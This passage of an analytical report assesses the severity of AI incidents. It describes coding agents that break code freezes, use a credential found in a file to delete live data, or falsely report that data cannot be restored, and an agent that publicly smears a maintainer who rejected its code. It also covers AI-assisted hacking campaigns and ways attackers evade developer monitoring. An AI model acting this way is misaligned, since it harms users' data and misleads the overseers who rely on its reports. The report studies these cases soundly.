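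Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the study gives every incident the same weight. A harmless demonstration therefore counts as much as a multimillion-dollar fraud. If the database recorded the whole Grok episode as one incident, its millions of images would add one to a monthly count that had recently averaged 13.

### A deepfake before an election

It can be hard to establish whether a political deepfake had any effect. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake audio recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to talk to a journalist about rigging the vote. His party came second, about five percentage points behind Robert Fico's Smer, and some commentators called the election the first to be swung by a deepfake.

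De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype*, found that claim too simple. They pointed to other reasons why voters were open to pro-Russian disinformation, including politicians who spread it themselves and low trust in institutions. The recording would have changed which party came first only if it made roughly 2.5% of voters switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or kept a larger number at home. The election result cannot show whether that happened, because it does not show who heard the recording or how they would otherwise have voted.

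## Cyber campaigns reported by AI developers

Much of what the public knows about AI-assisted hacking comes from the companies whose models the hackers used. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed two hacking campaigns that used its AI model, Claude. In the first, a criminal stole data and threatened to publish it. In the second, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state spied on companies and governments. Both were misuse, unlike the 2026 break-ins by agents that nobody had directed to attack. Outsiders have had to rely largely on Anthropic's word for these two campaigns, whereas police and the victim confirmed the Arup fraud, and anyone could sample Grok's public images.

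### Two campaigns that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a cybercriminal who used Claude Code, a coding agent, to break into organisations and extort them. The stolen data included medical information, bank details and US Social Security numbers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group the company calls GTG-1002, whose targets included technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days banning accounts and working out what the group had done.

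| | Extortion campaign | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible | One unnamed cybercriminal | A group that Anthropic considers Chinese state-sponsored |
| Targets | At least 17 organisations "potentially" affected in a month | Roughly 30 organisations |
| Confirmed intrusions | No total, but the descriptions imply at least four | "A handful" |
| Claude's share of the work | No percentage | 80–90% of tactical work |
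| What people decided | The goal and general preferences about methods | The targets, when to break in, how to use stolen credentials and which data to take |
| What Claude got wrong | No account of its mistakes | It overstated findings and sometimes made up data |

Some news reports made the campaigns sound more successful than Anthropic had. The Japan Times (2025) dropped Anthropic's qualifier "potentially" and wrote that the extortion scheme had "impacted at least 17 organizations". CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* said Anthropic had claimed that GTG-1002 breached at least 30 organisations, although Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of intrusions.

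Anthropic based the 80–90% figure on patterns of activity and on the pace and volume of requests, which reached several operations per second. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. By time, the person did about 1% to 14% of the work, but that share included the decision to break in.

The figure also seems to leave out the work of building the software that gave Claude its tasks. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built this software and that it was the hardest part of the whole system. The operators also had to check what Claude told them, because it reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

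It is less clear how autonomous the extortion campaign was. Klein said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODAloop. Anthropic's November report says people in that campaign were still "very much in the loop". Both could be true if the criminal gave directions and Claude carried them out, but according to the August report, Claude also helped choose which data to steal and how much to demand.

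### The dispute over GTG-1002

Criticism of the November report began within a day. Kevin Beaumont, a UK-based security researcher, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that help other defenders look for the same intruders. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable. A consultant quoted by The Stack complained that the report also did not indicate how Anthropic had identified the group. BleepingComputer, a security news site, asked for technical information and got no answer, according to its article in the AI Incident Database. In the database's title for the incident, the group "reportedly" used Claude, and the articles filed under it include Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025).

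Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up and which the hackers could have done with standard tools. This is a serious gap, because ordinary scanning software also performs thousands of operations without a person, so a campaign can be 90% automated with little help from AI.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. He also gave some of the evidence for the link to China, saying that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, that its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security, and that it mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. Private sharing may well have helped defenders, but it does not let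 the public check the claims, and Anthropic named no victims whom journalists could ask.

Klein estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. This is more informative than the 80–90% figure because it compares the campaign with one run by people alone, but it is still the company's own estimate, and CyberScoop's article includes no calculation to support it. If the estimate is roughly right, AI probably made less difference to GTG-1002 than to the lone extortionist, since a state can find ten hackers much more easily than a lone criminal can.

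Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could have built something in-house. She suggested that the hackers wanted people to notice them.

Later evidence supports Anthropic's general picture of AI-assisted hacking better than it supports the details of this case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, but this report also comes from Anthropic, and the best outside evidence concerns a different campaign.

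### Files recovered from an attack in Mexico

From December 2025, hackers used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in attacks on Mexican public bodies. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the attackers' long conversations with Claude among publicly accessible material online. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit said the attackers had taken 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Claims Journal describes a single hacker active for about a month, while Live Science describes a small group that breached nine agencies over two and a half months.

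Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved. It said Claude had refused some of the hacker's demands but not others. OpenAI also banned accounts, but said its tools had refused to help with anything that broke its rules.

*AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, attributes a larger role to OpenAI's models. Dragos examined more than 350 recovered files relating to one victim, Monterrey's water utility. It found that GPT models had processed data collected during the intrusion and that Claude had done most of the technical work. Claude wrote the attackers' 17,000-line main program, and AI reduced days or weeks of development to hours. Dragos also found that the techniques were already publicly available. These findings support both Anthropic's claim that a model can do most of the technical work in a real intrusion and Beaumont's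 point that such an intrusion may contain nothing new.

No government body has confirmed the thefts Gambit described. Mexican officials said in December that they were investigating breaches at public institutions, but it is unclear whether they meant these attacks. The national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied a breach. The tax authority dismissed the report, according to SC Media.

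There are other reasons to be careful with Gambit's totals. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the 195 million records presumably include companies, people who have died or duplicates. Gambit also published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, when it had a strong commercial reason to seek attention. Dragos's analysis relied on files Gambit had recovered and focused on the water utility, so it is much better evidence of what the AI did than of how much data the attackers took across Mexico.

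The attack on the utility also shows how AI can raise an incident's potential severity. The attackers had broken into the utility's office network and told Claude to gather information. They had shown no interest in industrial equipment and might never have targeted it without AI, but Claude identified a server connected to the systems that monitor and control the water supply, classified it as an important target and tried to get in. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attackers had reached the control systems.

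### The most serious cases of 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It gives more detail about what attackers took than the November 2025 report did, though it still names hardly any victims.

| Attackers, as Anthropic describes them | Targets | What they took or reached |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group (GTG-20006) | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Email from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority |
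| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective (GTG-50014) | No total | More than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates (GTG-10007) | About 50 organisations | Students' data from an education company, and citizens' names and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency |
| Russian-speaking criminal (GTG-50020) | Hotel-booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies | About 26 gigabytes from one victim, and an AI vendor's access keys |
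| One French-speaking political activist (GTG-50029) | 42 organisations | Internal access to at least 14, and 12–26 gigabytes, including records of party donors and members |

Each theft in the fraud cases took money from one victim, but some ShinyHunters affiliates harmed many organisations at once by breaking into a shared supplier. In one case, attackers broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another, attackers took data from thousands of customer organisations. These figures don't measure how badly each customer was harmed, but a single intrusion of this kind can do far more harm than the supplier's size would suggest.

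More autonomous attacks were not always more harmful; according to Anthropic, a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. The company argues that AI makes attacks cheaper without much changing the possible payoff, so more victims become worth attacking, as with fraud. The evidence that AI has increased the number of attacks one person can run seems clearer than the evidence that it has increased the most harm a single attack can do.

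Anthropic notes that Microsoft published a separate report in July 2026 on a method that the group behind the Russian campaign had used to steal data from hotel guests. The report corroborates the attacks, though not necessarily Claude's role in them.

In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had used AI to develop a working attack on a zero-day, a software flaw that the software's developer does not yet know about (SiliconANGLE, *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit*, 2026). They planned to use it on a large scale, which could have affected many organisations, but their own errors probably interfered with the plan. Google told the developer about the flaw, and a fix is now available. Google said that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, so possibly no organisations were affected.

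The potential severity depends on which of these explanations is right. If Google's discovery stopped a working attack, the criminals might have succeeded had Google found it a week later. But if their errors had already made the attack fail, the delay would have mattered only if they had also fixed those errors.

In February, Amazon researchers said that a small group had used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices in dozens of countries, Claims Journal reported. The number of organisations that suffered serious harm may be much smaller.

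### What developers see and choose to publish

Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a much larger pool of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. One attacker can use several accounts, so the number of campaigns may be lower. Still, the published cases are probably a small share of those Anthropic catches, and much more severe than average.

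Anthropic's choice of cases may also affect its conclusions about how much skill attackers need. The company says that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. But Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that how much attackers gain from AI depends largely on their skill. Both could be right if Anthropic is more likely to write about an amateur who did unusually well than about the many who failed.

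Published cases are more severe than the typical case, and they show only part of the total misuse. Anthropic can see only how Claude is used, and attackers can hide even that. The French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen access keys, which mixed the activity with that of the keys' real owners. Open-weight models are even harder to monitor, because anyone can download them and run them on their own computer, where the developer has no record of their use. Cisco Talos saw one attacker give up on a restricted model and switch to an uncensored one, which completed the task. A developer that bans an account may therefore count a campaign as disrupted when the attacker has only changed models.

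Companies that investigate attacks directly can fill part of this gap. According to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google did not believe that the criminals in its zero-day case had used its Gemini model. Google would therefore have missed the case if it had looked only at its own service. But an investigator who starts from a damaged network often cannot tell whether the attacker used AI.

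Developers also have reasons to publish some cases and withhold others. A report about state hackers using Claude shows that Anthropic polices its service, but it also advertises how capable the model is. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the GTG-1002 report "marketing guff". A company might leave out a case it noticed too late or one that would embarrass a customer. Outsiders cannot tell how much these motives have shaped the published record.

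### Money lost and physical damage

No financial loss has been publicly established for any of these campaigns. In the August 2025 case, the criminal demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000, and occasionally more, but Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid. If all 17 organisations had paid $500,000, the total would be $8.5 million, a third of Arup's loss, and the campaign would rate as Substantial on the five-level financial scale. If only two had paid the minimum, the total would be $150,000, which is Minor. Victims would have had to pay for investigation and repairs even if they paid no ransom.

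The criminal behind GTG-50020 sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from one theft, again with no reported payment. One attacker in the ShinyHunters cases claimed to have received $7,000. The money came from two bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, paid by companies the attacker had broken into and extorted.

The severity rating for a theft of personal data depends heavily on how the data is later used. If Gambit's record count for Mexico is right, an average loss of 51 cents per record would total $100 million and make the incident Severe. If nobody ever uses the data, the direct financial loss could be close to zero. Gambit did not know what, if anything, the attackers had done with the stolen identities.

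Money is an even worse measure of the harm from espionage. The Russian group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole software for a drone's vision system. The harm to Ukraine could be large if Russia used the stolen material on the battlefield, but the public may never learn whether it did.

No published account of these campaigns reports lasting damage to equipment or infrastructure. Attackers who broke into an energy company claimed they could remotely control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes, but Anthropic does not report that they actually did. Dragos says it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt industrial systems, and that current models provide no new capabilities specific to such systems.

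The failed attempt at the Monterrey water utility is the closest of these cases to an attack on physical infrastructure. To affect the water supply, the attackers would have had to get into the server, reach working controls from there and choose to use them harmfully. The evidence shows that Claude helped them attempt the first step, but not how likely the other two would have been.

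## Coding agents that deleted data

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. Unlike in the cases described so far, nobody intended the harm. Similar deletions followed elsewhere. In the two best-known cases, Replit and PocketOS, the data was recovered. It is less clear why the agents deleted it, partly because much of the publicity relied on the agents' own accounts, written afterwards.

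### Replit and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in ordinary language and an agent writes it. After nine days, the agent deleted his live production database. It held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent should not have changed anything without his permission.

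Lemkin said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but accounts differ on what the warnings were about. SaaStr's post connects them to code changes during the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) places the remark just after an account of the agent filling a database with 4,000 fictional people. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

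The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database because it had destroyed every version. This was wrong, and Lemkin got the data back with Replit's rollback function. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback would reverse database changes. SaaStr calls the false claim deception, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have made up an answer. The loss could have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent and started again.

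Within days, Replit announced that it would separate development databases from live ones and keep the agent out of the live ones by default. Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* also describes better rollbacks, an agent that consults the documentation and a planned chat-only mode. Replit first offered separate databases in a trial version for new apps and, according to its documentation, later kept development and live databases on different infrastructure. Separating them is probably the most important change, because it limits the damage even if the agent ignores its user. SaaStr noted that the changes did not enforce a code freeze.

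### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking management software for car rental companies. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume held both the live data and its backups.

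Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup, and rental companies had no record of customers who were arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

He published his account at that point, so it describes a much larger loss than PocketOS suffered in the end. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway later recovered all the data. The recovery presumably relied on the off-site copies that Railway keeps for disasters.

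Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane, who had created the token to manage web domains, wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, said narrower tokens existed but conceded that the process did not make the choice obvious. They agree that the token gave far more access than the work required.

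Not every Railway customer could count on a recovery like this. Eleven days earlier, a user had reported in the forum thread *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026) that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same command. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent. It is unclear whether Railway could also have recovered that user's data, or whether it made a special effort after Crane's post spread. Railway has since made these deletions reversible for 48 hours, as dashboard deletions already were.

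### Amazon's disputed outage

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption to one system after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The Financial Times reported this in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said Kiro had concluded that it should "delete and recreate the environment".

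Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro normally needs approval from two people, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected.

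Both accounts can be true. The permissions allowed the deletion, and Kiro chose to carry it out, if the Financial Times's sources are right. According to The Decoder, Amazon called the involvement of AI a coincidence and said the same thing could happen with any tool or manual action. But an engineer who could have deleted the environment might not have done so. Amazon's internal review might settle this, since it should show what the engineers asked for and what Kiro did.

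The newspaper also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false", but it made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

### A clean-up script and 48,218 files

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. He had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The agent needed to clear out an old test copy that contained 614 links to folders of live files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* explains that the agent wrote a script with a safeguard for such links, but the safeguard did not cover folders nested below them. The developer had no remote backup. The story comes from a Reddit post that no longer exists, so it is less well established than the other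 three.

| | Replit | PocketOS | Amazon | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission the agent held | One database for both development and live use | An account-wide token it found in a file | Its operator's, wider than expected | Access to live files through links |
| Time to detection | Unknown, apparently by the next session | Under 10 minutes | Unknown | Unknown, but the agent reported the deletion itself |
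| Data lost for good | None reported | None, according to Railway | None reported | 48,218 files |
| Cost | No figure | No figure, but over 30 hours of disruption | No figure | No figure |
| Company's account | Replit accepted that this should never have been possible | Railway blamed an overly broad token and an old deletion route | User error, not AI | None reported |

Nobody can place these cases reliably on the five-level financial scale without cost figures. In the PocketOS case, Crane does not say how many customers he has. If 200 rental companies had each lost $1,000, the total would have been $200,000, which is Minor. Reaching Substantial, the level of the Arup fraud, would take 1,000 companies each losing that amount.

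### Mistake, persistence or disregard

In each case, the agent may have made a mistake, persisted too far in trying to finish the task, or knowingly disregarded an instruction, and more than one of these can be true at once.

The Replit agent may have deleted live data by mistake. Development and live use shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised, and the agent's queries had just returned empty results, so it may have concluded that there was no data to lose. But a freeze forbids changes to a test database too, so this mistake does not explain why the agent made any change. Lemkin had been working with the agent for more than 100 hours, and the freeze instruction may have dropped out of the text available to it. However, he wrote on 20 July that it had broken another freeze in their first exchange of the day. It therefore seems likely that the agent knowingly disregarded the freeze,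 but not that it intended to destroy live data. The evidence of persistence is weaker, because no account describes the agent trying to get past a block.

Persistence fits the PocketOS incident better. When the agent met an obstacle, it looked for another credential and used one that nobody had given it for the task. Railway confirmed both the token and the deletion command, so the evidence for these actions does not depend on the agent's own account. The scale of the damage was probably a mistake, because the agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The evidence that the agent knowingly disregarded a rule is weaker. The rule it later quoted prohibited destructive commands in Git, a version-control system, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume violates the spirit of that rule, but the wording does not cover it.

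The safest label for the Amazon incident is still "unclear", though the public evidence fits a plain mistake at least as well as any other explanation. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and no report mentions an instruction against deletion or a block that Kiro tried to overcome. Kiro apparently did not need to evade the two-person approval, because its operator's permissions let it proceed.

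The loss of the 48,218 files looks like a mistake, even though the developer had told Claude Code to leave them alone. An agent disregarding the instruction would have had little reason to write a safeguard for the links. The agent may also have been somewhat too persistent, since it wrote its own clean-up script after finding that the existing tool could not do the job.

### What evidence would settle it

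Complete logs would help most, because a command alone rarely shows why the agent ran it. The logs would show whether the instruction was still in the text available to the agent, what the agent wrote before it acted, which checks it made and whether anything had blocked it.

Investigators could also recreate the moment before a deletion and run the agent many times, changing one thing at a time. If, for example, the agent deletes the database in 30 of 100 runs, and clearly labeling it "live data" reduces this to 2, the agent was probably confused about which database it had. If fixing the faulty credentials causes the drop instead, persistence is more likely. If the agent still deletes the data about 30 times with a clear label, working credentials and the freeze repeated in the latest message, knowing disregard is the best explanation. The public accounts of these four cases include no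 such test.

Some accounts of these incidents include confessions by the agents. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and Crane presented the Cursor agent's reply as an admission "on the record". But a model can easily write a plausible confession, especially when the user's question suggests the answer. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin asked Replit's agent whether it had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze". The same agent was wrong about whether he could restore the data, which is much easier to check than its own motives.

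In its PocketOS confession, the agent wrote that it had guessed, which suggests a mistake, and that it had violated every principle it was given, which suggests disregard for them. A confession can still contain claims that investigators can check. For example, Crane compared the rules the agent quoted with Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules, and found them consistent.

### What set the size of the loss

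The amount of data lost for good depended on three things:

permanent loss = data the agent could reach × share it deleted before anyone stopped it × share with no separate copy

If any of these factors is zero, there is no permanent loss, whatever the agent's motive. The PocketOS agent's decision would have been harmless if its token could only manage domains. The formula leaves out disruption, which was most of the harm in that case.

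Backups made the clearest difference to how much data was lost. In November 2026, Claude accidentally deleted a year of law professor William Baude's lecture notes, which he recovered from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The developer with 48,218 missing files had no backup. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a case where Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and backups restored only part of the data.

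When a backup fails, a deletion can delay a project whether or not AI caused it. In October 2026, a Swedish television production lost the finished edit of an entire season. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted it, but the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). Digital Trends reported that the raw footage survived, but TV4 postponed the show from 22 November to 2027 (*A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*).

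The deletions happened too fast for users to intervene. Claude Code's script deleted about 540 files a second, so even an attentive user would have lost thousands before reacting. A delay before deletion becomes final solves much of this problem. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, which would have been soon enough if Railway's 48-hour window had applied to the command the agent used.

### Wider permissions

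Whether an agent was misaligned or simply made a mistake had little to do with how much data was permanently lost. Among the four main cases, the only complete and permanent loss came from what looks like a simple mistake. The data was recovered in the Replit and PocketOS cases, where a misalignment-like failure is more plausible. An agent with wider permissions can therefore do more damage even if it becomes no more likely to disobey. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) also warns that an agent may take further actions based on one wrong decision.

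The PocketOS case also shows that an agent effectively has the permissions of every credential it can find. If the token had belonged to an employee with control over Railway's systems, the same command might have reached many companies' data. The loss would have been permanent only if the deletion had also taken effect immediately and included the off-site copies. Each of these conditions makes permanent loss across many companies less likely, and the case does not show how likely all three are to occur together.

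These cases also don't establish a rate of deletions per agent run. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but calculating a rate would also require the number of runs that went well. The successful recoveries show that backups work against careless deletion. They are much weaker evidence that backups would work against an agent that tried to destroy them, because none of these agents is known to have tried to destroy a separate backup.

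## Collections of agent misbehaviour scored for severity

Two research groups have collected incidents of AI agent misbehaviour in bulk and scored their severity, though neither set of scores measures harm. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, found 698 incidents in posts on X. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compiled 44, mostly from its own tests and AI developers' published documents.

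### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) counts cases of "scheming", defined as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. It also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which can be misaligned but not covert, or covert but not misaligned. An agent that openly ignores an instruction therefore counts as scheming-related.

| Step | What the researchers did | What remained |
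|---|---|---|
| Collect | Searched X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screen | Had a cheap language model discard posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep doubtful ones | 183,420 reports |
| Score | Had Claude Opus 4.6 read each post and its images and give a score from 0 to 9, then kept scores of 5 or more | 895 credible reports |
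| Merge | Combined reports of the same event | 698 incidents |

The last step matters because a few events drew many posts. In one, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored repeated commands to stop. That event accounted for 112 of the 895 reports.

The researchers first sorted posts with similar wording into 809 groups. They then merged groups that named the same AI product and the same kind of action within 60 days, provided the wording was at least slightly similar, which left 690. Finally, they checked every group of three or more posts and corrected the errors they found, which brought the total to 698. The paper describes this last check as manual, but its software list says Claude Opus 4.6 was used for it.

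Some duplicates remain. The check counted five posts about Replit as five incidents, although two described the same database deletion and two others the same erased codebase. A few extra entries hardly change the total of 698. The collection uses the dates of posts, and the events they describe may have happened much earlier. The database deletion, for example, appears to be the one that Jason Lemkin reported in July 2025, three months before the collection period began.

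### What a score of 5 or 8 means

| Score | Incidents | Share | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 516 | 74% | Clear evidence, but partial, open to some doubt or about something minor |
| 6 | 152 | 22% | Strong evidence of behaviour limited in scope or severity |
| 7 | 29 | 4% | Strong, verifiable evidence of behaviour that is either strategic or notably covert |
| 8 | 1 | 0.1% | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert |
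| 9 | 0 | 0% | Unmistakable evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour |

The scores combine the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, so an incident can get a 5 either because the agent did something trivial or because the screenshot cut off half the conversation. Under the model's instructions, a well-evidenced minor incident should score higher than a dramatic claim with no evidence, and a post without a transcript should normally score 0. The loss of a whole company's data would probably not appear among the 698 incidents if the user posted no screenshot.

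This is a sensible way to decide which posts deserve a closer look. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the scores are meant for that, not as an absolute measure of severity. But because the scores are assigned this way, the drop from 516 incidents to one does not show how harm is distributed.

The most serious harm in the collection is described in a lawsuit, which alleges that an OpenAI chatbot validated a vulnerable person's paranoid beliefs before a murder-suicide. If the allegations are true, at least two people died, which would be Substantial on the five-level scale for physical harm. The incident still scored at most 7, since the only 8 went to a different incident. According to the paper, the chatbot may not have "understood" that it was breaking OpenAI's rules, so this is a weak example of scheming however serious the harm.

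The model rated harm separately. Its instructions defined seven levels, from none to catastrophic, but its answer form had only five and stopped at "very high". The paper's discussion of harm describes the damage in words and doesn't count incidents at each level. Most of the damage was limited, minor or easy to reverse, often because the user had a backup. The exceptions include an erased hard drive that held years of photographs, and an agent that sent about $270,000 in cryptocurrency to a stranger who had asked for far less. That loss would be Minor on the financial scale. The incident is also partly misuse, since the stranger manipulated the agent.

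According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the more severe harms are hard to attribute to scheming, and several could have happened because an agent misunderstood its instructions.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The only incident with a score of 8 took place in February 2026. An agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running AI agents, proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that accused him by name of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". Some posts on X about the incident said the agent also resubmitted the code under a different persona.

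The evidence for this incident is unusually good for the collection because it comes from more than one side. Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later published the agent's standing instructions. These did not explicitly call for anything like the attack, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues concluded that malicious instructions were probably not the cause. But the owner had a reason to play down their own part, and the standing instructions do not rule out a later message telling the agent to retaliate.

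If the owner's account is right, this was a persistent misalignment-like failure, since the agent kept pressing for its code after a refusal. The agent was hardly covert, because it attacked someone by name in a public blog post, so the high score must come mainly from the sequence of steps and the attempt to pressure a person.

The realised harm was an attack on one man's reputation. If he had given in, the most likely result would have been an unwanted change to a chart library, since nothing in the paper suggests that the code was malicious. The agent in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise used similar pressure to promote malicious code, so the potential harm there was much greater. The matplotlib case matters mainly as evidence that an agent in ordinary use may try to coerce a person who stands in its way.

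### How reliable the scoring is

Two human experts and nine language models scored the same 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ), where *w*ᵢⱼ is proportional to (*i* − *j*)²

*O*ᵢⱼ is the share of posts to which one rater gave score *i* and the other gave *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. Because the difference is squared, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. The two humans reached 0.70, so their weighted disagreement was 30% of what chance would produce. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against the humans' consensus.

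This comparison doesn't show that the model scores posts better than people do. The consensus was normally the average of the two human scores, which is steadier than either score alone, so a third human might also have agreed with it more closely than the first two agreed with each other. The researchers also chose Opus 4.6 because it did best of the nine models on these same 52 posts, which probably makes its result look a little better than it should.

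A larger problem is that 74% of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counts. The true total would be 182 if the model scores one point too high, and would include every incident that got a 4 if it scores one point too low.

Many of the 895 reports could also be false positives even if the model is rarely wrong, because almost all of the 183,420 reports scored below 5. If the model wrongly gave a 5 or more to one in 500 of the posts that should have scored lower, about 365 of the 895 reports (41%) would be false. The test on 52 posts cannot rule this out, since the researchers picked those posts to include examples of each behaviour. They did instruct the model to choose the lower score when in doubt, which should help. They also acknowledge that some fake screenshots may have got through.

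Undercounting is probably the larger error. An incident is counted only if someone notices the behaviour, finds it worth mentioning and posts it on X with a picture, and many developers cannot share their employer's conversations. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count.

### Whether incidents are increasing

The collection contains 65 incidents from the first month and 319 from the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, reports that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, so the share of them that became incidents roughly tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. Posts that mentioned AI alongside any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. More discussion of AI therefore cannot explain most of the increase in incidents.

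The rise is far too large to be chance, but the comparison with other posts does not show what caused it. OpenClaw and several models suited to agent work came out during these five months. If people ran five times as many agents in March as in October, incidents could have risen 4.9-fold while each run was about as safe as before. Users may also have posted more incidents because they learned that screenshots of misbehaving agents attract attention. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention both explanations, as well as a real change in how models behave, and say their method cannot separate them.

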